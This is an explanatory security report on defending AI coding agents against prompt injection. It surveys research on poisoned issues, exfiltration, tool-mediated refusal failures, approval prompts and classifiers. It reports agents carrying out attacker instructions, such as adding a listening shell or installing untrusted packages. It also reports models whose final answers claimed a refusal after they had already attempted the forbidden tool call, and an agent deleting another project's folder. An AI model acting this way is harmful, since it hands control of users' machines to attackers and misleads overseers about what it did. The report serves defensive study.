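The issue tracker deserves attention first because it is the easiest place for an attacker to reach and she uses it every day. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) is a benchmark of malicious issue text that asks an agent to install a poisoned package, weaken its own instruction file, or add a script that runs repeatedly. The benchmark comprised 4,176 runs with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and its headline success rate was 79%. Making the tracker private would help only if the text in it comes from colleagues, since a private tracker that copies in customer emails still contains text written by strangers.

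The file tool is restricted to the projects folder, but this offers less protection than it appears to because the shell tool can write anywhere her account can, including to startup files and the agent's own settings. The restriction would matter much more if she removed or confined the shell. Even then, the file tool could modify the project's build scripts.

An attacker can also use the tracker to extract information. If the agent follows instructions in an issue to read a secret and include it in a comment, the tool server will publish the secret on a page that anyone can read. This requires no malware, and the developer might see only that the agent had replied to a bug report. If she never needs the agent to post comments, she can give the server a read-only key.

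Some attacks would use more than one row. For example, a malicious issue might lead the agent to edit the project's instruction file, which the agent would load in a later session, after the developer had closed the issue. Checking the rows separately would miss this, so it helps to check whether each one lets an attacker write to something listed in another. The issues, the setup notes and the packages all do.

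## How far the model's own refusal can be relied on

A model can stop an attack by declining to propose the harmful tool call, which requires no setup by the user. This would have stopped most of the attacks described so far before the host had anything to run. Plugin4Shell is an exception because the host itself installs the altered code. Models released in 2026 seem to resist planted instructions much better than those released in 2025, but the best evidence for this comes from tests of data theft and fraud. Outside researchers have also kept finding attacks that work.

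### Why a model may carry out an action it could recognise

In 2025, Claude 3.7 explained why a listening shell was dangerous and then added one to the startup file. It had the knowledge it needed to refuse, so something other than missing knowledge must have caused the failure.

One likely cause is that models learn to react to particular wording. Developers teach refusal with examples of harmful requests, and a model can pick up on whatever those examples have in common. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests, and found far more openly incriminating phrases than real attackers use. Even unskilled criminals, for example, rarely say that they plan to commit identity theft. A model can do well on such data by recognizing these phrases, as Llama seemed to do in the 2025 tests.

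A technical request may give the model little reason to refuse. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that the purpose of a cyberattack often disappears among the technical steps. Administrators add login keys, edit startup files and schedule jobs every day, and they ask for these changes in the same words an intruder would use. The model usually can't check who owns the computer or the key.

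The model may also be wrong about who is asking. It receives the user's question, the host's instructions and the tool results as one long text, with markers showing where each speaker begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when the markers conflict with the style of the text, the representation follows the style. If a passage in a downloaded file reads like a user's request, the model tends to represent it as one and give it the user's authority. Coding agents are particularly exposed because project files are full of legitimate instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) notes that an attacker can describe a harmful step in neutral language, for instance as something needed for debugging, and the agent may take it for a project requirement.

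### Refusing in chat but acting through a tool

Most refusal training and testing has dealt with what a model writes to a user. Three studies from 2026 examined whether a model's refusals carry over when it can act.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests. In ordinary conversation, seven of the eight refused at least 89% of them. When the researchers supplied tools and told the models to use them, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%.

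In the intermediate conditions, a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools made little consistent difference. Supplying the tools made all eight models refuse less often, even when the instructions still told them to answer in words. Connecting a tool server may therefore make a model less likely to refuse even before anyone asks it to use the server.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. This would explain how a model can describe a danger correctly and go ahead anyway. The researchers could only examine open models, so their work doesn't show whether the same thing happened in Claude.

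*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by counting only the requests that a model had already refused in chat. Across five open models, between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The 10% figure, for Command R 7B, makes the model look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of all harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut Gemma 3 27B's failure rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's fell only from 63% to 39%.

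Gupta and colleagues then tried restoring the internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model stop using tools. A stronger intervention prevented nearly all of them, but the models also stopped making harmless tool calls or wrote worse answers. The requests concerned finance, health care, education and law, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail to refuse requests involving startup files.

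Larger commercial models show some of the same behaviour. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools. In every model they found cases where the final answer refused the request although the model had already attempted the forbidden call. Even with explicit safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. The models attempted forbidden calls as often when those calls were blocked as when they were not. Anyone testing a setup has to check the record of tool calls, because judging by the agent's replies alone would have counted those 219 cases as refusals.

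### The data set of falsely benign requests

To measure refusal with file tools in particular, Halloran built a collection of falsely benign requests from attacks that people already knew about:

1. He started with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list of known security flaws, and kept about 34,000 entries related to malicious code execution, remote access and credential theft.
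2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned each entry into a sequence of Linux commands.
3. The model then judged whether an agent could achieve the same result with the ten tools of the MCP file server, which read, write, edit, move and search for files.
4. For each attack that passed, it wrote out the tool calls and a friendly request that would lead to them.

This produced 1,150 requests, or about one for every 30 entries. Halloran used 1,035 for training and kept 115 for testing. He also needed harmless requests, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Claude wrote these by inventing useful tasks for each tool in roles such as system administrator or AI researcher. Halloran checked all the harmless examples by hand but only a sample of the attacks.

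In one of the published attacks, someone casually asks to look through a program's logs because they might contain hints about credentials. An administrator investigating a leak could make the same request. The data set labels it an attack because of where it came from and counts compliance as a failure, so a model with a perfect score would probably refuse some people with good reasons. The harmless test requests don't measure this problem, because Claude wrote them as separate tasks rather than as legitimate versions of the attacks. In his May 2025 paper, Halloran found that models still accepted nearly all the harmless requests after he had trained them to refuse attacks. That is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show that the models could tell an owner adding a key from an intruder doing the same.

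### Strict, majority and mean refusal

Because a model may answer the same request differently each time, Halloran tried every test request ten times. He defined three ways to summarise the results:

- **Strict refusal** is the share of requests that the model refused on all ten attempts.
- **Majority refusal** is the share that it refused on more than half of them.
- **Mean refusal** is the average share of attempts that it refused.

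A model's mean refusal rate can understate the risk when one success is enough to give an attacker access to a computer. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an attacker with ten attempts will probably succeed.

| Chance of refusing one attempt | Chance of refusing all 10 | Chance of refusing all 100 |
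|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Attackers often get many attempts. A hundred agents may read the same poisoned web page, and a planted file can turn up every time the user searches for its topic. If the attacker gets only one attempt against one user, the mean refusal rate is the better guide.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, since some requests are harder for a model to refuse than others. In Halloran's May 2025 paper, Llama-3.1-8B with both of the remedies described below had a majority refusal rate of 99.1%, a mean of 97% and a strict rate of 79.8%. If it had refused every request with the same 97% probability, the strict rate would have been about 74%, so the failures must have clustered on certain requests. The majority rate still makes the model look almost perfect, although it complied at least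 once with more than one request in five.

Halloran argues that tests of agents with tools should report strict refusal. That seems right for attacks that give someone control of a computer, provided testers also state the number of attempts. The strict rate can fall but not rise if a tester goes from ten attempts to a hundred.

### Preference training and retrieved examples

The five models in Halloran's 2026 study were small and open, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The table gives their mean refusal rates on the 115 test attacks. The columns that involve training show results for the better of two training methods.

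| Model | As released | After preference training | With retrieved examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 19% | 64% | 68% |

Halloran changed the model itself using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same request. For an attack, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the sequence of tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred answer used the right tool and the rejected one used the opposite tool, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

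During training, DPO compares the model with a copy of the original. For each answer, it computes the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving that answer to the original's. Training increases this value for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This makes the model relatively more likely to refuse attacks, while the comparison with the original keeps it from changing too much elsewhere. The other method, SafeDPO, adds an adjustment based on labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe.

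Neither DPO nor SafeDPO raised any model's refusal rate above 47%. On average, DPO multiplied the rate by 1.4 and SafeDPO by 1.6, but the two DeepSeek models hardly improved. Too little training doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the 2025 experiments Halloran extended the larger DeepSeek model's training from 15 to 90 passes through the data, and strict refusal didn't improve significantly.

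His other remedy, RAG-Pref, leaves the model unchanged and gives it examples at the moment it has to decide. It relies on the kind of search by meaning that delivered the planted instructions in RADE, but here the defender controls the collection:

1. The system converts the user's request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the most similar entries in a store of harmless examples and in a separate store of attacks.
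3. It adds both sets to the model's instructions, and tells the model to follow the harmless examples and avoid the attacks.
4. The model answers the request with those examples in view.

RAG-Pref roughly tripled refusal on average. The contrast between good and bad examples appears to be essential, because ordinary retrieval without it did much worse and lowered refusal in two of the models. For the largest model, preparing the examples for RAG-Pref took about six seconds, compared with more than 13 hours for DPO training, though answering the test requests then took 1.8 hours instead of 1.4.

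The gain may be smaller against a real attacker. The test attacks came from the same process as the stored ones, so a search would often find a similar one. An attacker who knew the store's contents could write a request that resembled the harmless examples, and Halloran leaves tests of such attacks to future work. The table also shows that results vary widely between models. RAG-Pref alone took Llama-3.1-8B to 95% but a smaller model in the same family only to 28%, so users of other models can't assume a threefold gain.

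### Larger models with real tool servers

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *MCP-SafetyBench*, all but one from 2025 and most much larger than Halloran's. They added one attack to each of 245 tasks that used real MCP servers for work such as financial analysis and managing code repositories. The attacks succeeded in 29.8% of tasks with Qwen3-235B, the most resistant model, and in 48.2% with OpenAI's o4-mini.

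Those overall figures are a fairly weak measure of refusal. Three-quarters of the attacks came from a tampered tool server, and another 12% altered messages inside the host, where a model may have no sign that anything is wrong. Attacks that forged identity information in the host succeeded every time against all 13 models.

In the attacks closest to the 2025 tests, the user's own request contained the harmful instruction. Malicious code execution succeeded 26% of the time on average, ranging from zero for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Remote access succeeded 13% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 30%. All the individual rates are multiples of ten, which suggests there were only about ten tasks of each type.

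Claude 3.7 scored zero on both, although the same model had added a listening shell and an attacker's login key in Radosevich and Halloran's tests. A model can pass a small set of tests and still fail when someone words or delivers the request differently.

Zong and colleagues also tested a safety prompt, a long instruction to stop when an action might damage system files, expose credentials or serve a hidden purpose. It made no significant difference across all attacks combined, but it lowered the success rate of malicious code execution by about 22 percentage points and of remote access by 11, which would leave average rates of roughly 5% and 2%. Some other attacks became more successful, including those that use a malicious tool with nearly the same name as a trusted one. Such a prompt is probably worth adding for someone worried mainly about code execution and remote access, since it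 takes almost no effort, but the model may still not follow it.

The models may resist some attacks simply because they often fail to complete tasks. Models that completed more of their assigned tasks under attack also tended to let more attacks succeed. Even with no attack, GPT-5 completed 46% of the tasks, and no other model completed more than about 31%.

The host matters as well as the model. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of host and model, including recent Claude and Codex models. The attacker changed only a project's setup documents, to make the agent install a package with the wrong name, from an untrusted source or in a version with known flaws. Most combinations caught obviously misspelled package names, but nearly all missed packages from untrusted sources.

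Bagmar and Saraf compared hosts while keeping the model the same. The agent caught an untrusted source in all 10 runs with one host, but in only 9 of 30 with other hosts. The advantage reversed when they used a different kind of untrusted source. A model that does well in one product therefore may not do well in another.

These agents often had the knowledge to catch the attack. One installed a misspelled package and, when asked whether it had verified the package, fully described the checks it had skipped. Prompts that mentioned security helped, but only against the danger they named. A user who warns an agent about misspelled package names may get no extra protection against untrusted sources.

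### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The strongest evidence in favour of current models comes from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

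Each product ran with and without its added safeguards. Claude Code's safeguards came from its auto mode, in which a permission classifier reviews actions and another check screens tool results for planted instructions. Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

| Model and host | Attacks that succeeded with added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | None of 720 | 0.09% on average |
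| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Only the right-hand column bears on the model's own refusal. If Anthropic's average covers the same three models, 0.09% amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about one time in five, though it ran at its highest reasoning setting. It did worse on tasks that involved controlling a browser.

Anthropic paid for the tests and published them to support a product decision, so some caution is reasonable. However, the design doesn't obviously favour Claude, because the attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 and so might work better on its successors than on another company's model. The comparison with Codex may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

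A bigger limitation for anyone connecting file and shell tools is that the test scenarios mainly involved stealing sensitive data, financial fraud and phishing for passwords, rather than opening a shell or adding a line to a startup file. Those last two actions can look more like routine maintenance, so a model might refuse them less often. The tests also used planted instructions that conflicted with what the user wanted, so they don't show what Claude would do if the user disguised a malicious request as a benign one.

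Other results from 2026 are much less favourable. Most of Birhan and colleagues' code-execution attacks succeeded against a set of models that included Opus 4.7, and the instruction file that Forever Security's researchers wrote for Claude Code worked about half the time. These tests differ too much from the Trajectory Labs evaluation to average the results, but they make it hard to treat 0.09% as a general failure rate for Claude.

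Some of the difference probably comes from how the attacks were chosen. Trajectory Labs tested models with a fixed set of attacks that hadn't been written for those models. A real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works on the model the victim uses, then send that version to everyone. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that, by his account, worked 80% of the time.

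## What people catch when asked to approve each action

If the model proposes a harmful call, an approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop it. The user has information the model lacks, such as whether she wanted a new login key on her computer. But the prompt helps only if she reads and understands it. In a test with more than a thousand people, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command.

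### What the specification recommends

In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the host ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It also recommends that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The inputs matter for code execution too, because a prompt showing only "edit file" leaves out which file the tool will edit and what it will add.

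All of these recommendations use the word "SHOULD" in capitals, which in internet standards means that developers may do otherwise if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. The draft overview of the Model Context Protocol specification has stronger wording, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview defines such words as binding only when they are in capitals. The protocol also can't enforce consent, so a host that never asks the user anything can still connect to tool servers and run their tools.

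Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people use approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

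The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
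| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either the person or the classifier veto a command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where a second check was most needed, perhaps because the commands that the classifier allowed also looked harmless to people.

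The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since those who quickly clicked through prompts may have got further into a session.

The rate for developers at work may not be 13.6%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier. Its article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise.

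People did much better in two smaller experiments, both described below. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked one group to allow or deny every action in a simulated day, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people with a conventional prompt blocked 45% of unsafe requests.

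A likely reason is that bad requests were common in these experiments. They made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where participants also had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request in the middle of a coding task, which is much closer to what a developer faces. The low figure may therefore better reflect everyday use, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

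### How people handle prompts at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they read and push back on things they can judge, such as a description of what the agent intends to do. It is weaker evidence about security, since people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

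Developers' own accounts are consistent with these findings. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

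People also look more closely at requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights. These habits are sensible, but an attacker doesn't need administrator rights to change a startup file or add a login key.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that uses a language such as Python, but doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all active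 users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule permits nearly any command.

### Why permission to run scripts is permission to run anything

A rule that allows Python is broader than it may sound. It names one program, but that program is an interpreter, which carries out whatever instructions it's given in a particular language. Those instructions can delete files, send data over the network or start other programs, including a shell. A user who allows every Python command and forbids the usual command for deleting files hasn't prevented deletion, because a short Python script can do the same thing.

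An agent can also write the script itself with a file tool. The allow rule then lets it run the script through the interpreter without a prompt. An attacker who controls the agent through planted instructions can do the same. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules for this reason, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Even a one-time approval can cover more than the user realises. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, notes that a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports had both problems). People mostly post such reports when something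 has gone wrong, so these counts don't show how often approval fails.

The study also shows how a small task can lead to a broad permission. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a long command and included an option to stop asking about the editing program the command used. Someone who chose that option to finish the task would have given Codex standing permission to use the program on other files.

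### Asking less often

If people pay less attention after 50 prompts, hosts can show them fewer by allowing harmless actions, such as reading a project file, and asking only about actions that could do damage. A sandbox also reduces the number of prompts, because the host doesn't need to ask about actions that stay inside it.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little explanation or control.

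In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. One group had to allow or deny every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on each action.

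Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. Some of those actions were minor, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have been happy to accept them. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, a user who sets every rule to "ask" has to make each decision later, when she may be busy.

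The timing of a prompt also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when to interrupt a long task to minimize the time users spend finding and repairing the agent's mistakes. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The checks are useful for ordinary errors, which the agent can go back and correct. They are less useful against attacks, because an attacker who gets into the computer between two checks may copy the user's files before the second one.

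*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes holding back the agent's file changes until the user has reviewed them together. In one example, the agent runs a script, and the review lists a new key in the login-key file and a changed startup file, both of which the user can discard. The user makes one decision based on what the commands did, instead of guessing about each one beforehand. The system still needs the user's approval before the agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo that. Holding back file changes also wouldn't stop a script from opening a connection to an attacker while it runs.

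### Showing the effect and where the request came from

Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should contain. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it had built the file from the raw invoices. A reviewer who didn't know about the earlier steps would see nothing wrong with the request.

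| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

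Showing the inputs, as the MCP specification recommends, seems to help, but people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with both the best version and the log.

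Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour. Few developers would put up with that, so a host can show this much detail only if it prompts them rarely.

For a startup file, a prompt that stated the effect might say that every time the user opens a terminal, the change would let anyone who connects control her account. It could add that the command came from a web page the agent had read. The user could then decide whether she trusted the page, which would have been useful in the recipe attack. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log at the same time, so their results don't isolate the benefit of information about the source.

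The agent shouldn't write this explanation, because planted instructions may have influenced the agent. In the 2025 credential-theft demonstration, Claude described the attacker's instruction as a security monitoring feature. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor, separate from the agent, that records the actual tool calls and tracks which files the agent used to make others. In a separate test, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations. A confident but incomplete summary could reassure a user who would otherwise have looked more closely, so the approval prompt should link to the evidence and show where evidence is missing.

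### Limiting what consent covers

An "Always allow" approval often covers a whole tool. A user who wants an agent to edit one report may give it permission to edit every file the tool server can reach, including startup files if the server has access to the home folder. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, note that even a rule limited to one project may control only when the agent can use the tool without asking, not which files the tool can open.

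They built ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its tool servers and offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the current folder. If a later call goes beyond that choice, ConLeash asks again. The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them. A tool-wide "always allow" caught none because it never asks again. These were ordinary sessions, so such a call wasn't necessarily an attack. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

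Narrower permissions also seem to suit users. In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Users who do this with ConLeash grant a permission that covers only one folder or one recipient.

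Consent should also expire. An approval given for one afternoon's work can otherwise remain in force for months, while the project's files and contributors change. ConLeash doesn't yet support limits such as "for today", so its results don't show how well expiry works. Users can delete old rules, but Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow permissions. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since a tired user may approve the same request ten times without wanting a permanent rule.

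### Changes a person should still review

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems a business or its customers depend on). The tester study doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured how people responded to one prompt in a stream of routine ones. Someone reviewing a single important change can set aside time for it and look at the files involved.

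Wang and colleagues argue that people are necessary because a request often leaves out information that only the user has. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the request may not mention that a colleague is due to receive access on Monday, or that a key belongs to someone who left the company. An attacker may also be able to mislead the reviewing model with the same text that misled the agent. These are strong reasons to ask a person about unusual changes, but not about every command.

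On a developer's own computer, the changes that deserve this attention include edits to startup files, login keys, scheduled jobs and the agent's configuration. Most people make these changes rarely, so reviewing each one properly takes little time overall. But even with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues took the simpler approach of making deletions and changing system settings themselves.

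## Automated checks that review an action before it runs

An automated check can review every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's tester study, a permission classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But a check can only use the information its designers give it. Some checks examine only the command's text, while others also compare the command with what the user asked for. A newer kind runs the command in a disposable copy of the working environment and examines what the command did.

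### Rules that match a command's text

Many hosts compare a proposed command with a list of patterns written by the host's maker or the user. A match can allow the command, block it or trigger a request for user approval. These rules are fast and always produce the same result for the same command.

A pattern blocklist can miss dangerous shell commands because the same command can be written in many forms, and the list catches only those its patterns match. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 22 patterns on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. The list blocked none of the safe commands but missed 83% of the dangerous ones.

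CARE, their own system, also relies mainly on fixed rules but analyses the command more closely. It puts the command into a standard form without running it, then gives it four scores:

- **Action:** what kind of thing the command does, such as reading, deleting or making a change that persists.
- **Location:** which files it touches, and whether it reads or writes them.
- **Pattern:** whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns.
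- **Structure:** whether it is built in a suspicious way, for instance by handing text to another program to execute.

The total is a weighted average, with weights that add up to one:

score = w₁ × action + w₂ × location + w₃ × pattern + w₄ × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below a lower threshold and blocks one that scores above an upper threshold. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise has a language model review it.

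With its language model turned off and all doubtful commands blocked, CARE missed 24% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 1.8% of the safe ones. It took about a third of a millisecond per command. Turning the language model on lowered the share of safe commands blocked to 0.9%, or three fewer commands, but caught no more dangerous ones. A language model working alone to judge every command missed 33% of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 11% of the safe ones.

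Location mattered more than the list of risky patterns. Without the location score, CARE missed 47% of the dangerous commands, compared with 39% without the list.

These figures may make CARE look better than it is, because Liu and colleagues tuned it on other commands from the same public collections. They also tested it on 600 attack commands written by a language model. Of these attacks, 37% ran and succeeded even with the version that blocked all doubtful commands.

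CARE doesn't receive the user's request or the conversation, so it can't check whether the user wanted a login key added. When a command starts a project script, CARE checks only the command's text, not the script's contents.

Fixed rules are therefore best for actions that should be treated the same way whatever the user is doing. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose rule depends on a file's location, which avoids having to guess the purpose of an edit. Agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder. The paper explains that a write to a startup file or the agent's configuration without approval could change the agent's own permissions.

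In Claude Code, a deny rule takes effect before any classifier runs. But Anthropic warns that a rule that matches the start of a command can miss the same action written differently. Even a narrow allow rule may let through a dangerous argument that its author didn't foresee. Users can make Claude Code ignore their allow rules for shell commands and send nearly all such commands to the classifier, but this makes each one slower.

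### Which actions auto mode reviews

Auto mode, which Anthropic released for Claude Code in March 2026, replaces most approval prompts with a permission classifier. It is now the default for new sessions in the terminal. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, but sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any code.
2. It approves actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder.
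3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and calls to outside tool servers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits in the project folder skip review because this saves time and developers can inspect them later through version control. This leaves a gap for build scripts, which are in that folder. The classifier is supposed to consider what a script does if the agent changes it and then runs it, but auto mode doesn't check the script when the developer runs it in her own terminal.

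Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists startup files as protected, along with Claude Code's own configuration and several files that development tools run automatically. In auto mode, edits to these files normally go to the classifier even if the file is inside the project folder or the edit matches an allow rule.

The list doesn't include the login-key file. That file is normally outside the project, so the classifier would still review an edit to it unless an allow rule applied. Starting Claude Code in the home folder makes the file part of the project, which is a good reason to start it in a narrower folder.

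### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

Suppose a document contains an instruction for the agent to send the user's secrets to an outside address. The classifier never receives the document, but it receives the call that would send the secrets, and the user's messages contain no request to send them.

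This separation keeps the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier, so if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then did worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

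Some outside text can still reach the classifier through a project's CLAUDE.md, which the agent also receives. If someone else wrote the project, they may have written that file too. Anthropic prevents a project's settings files from adding classifier rules, since whoever wrote a downloaded project could otherwise use them to create exceptions. Developers should still read an unfamiliar project's CLAUDE.md before starting an agent there.

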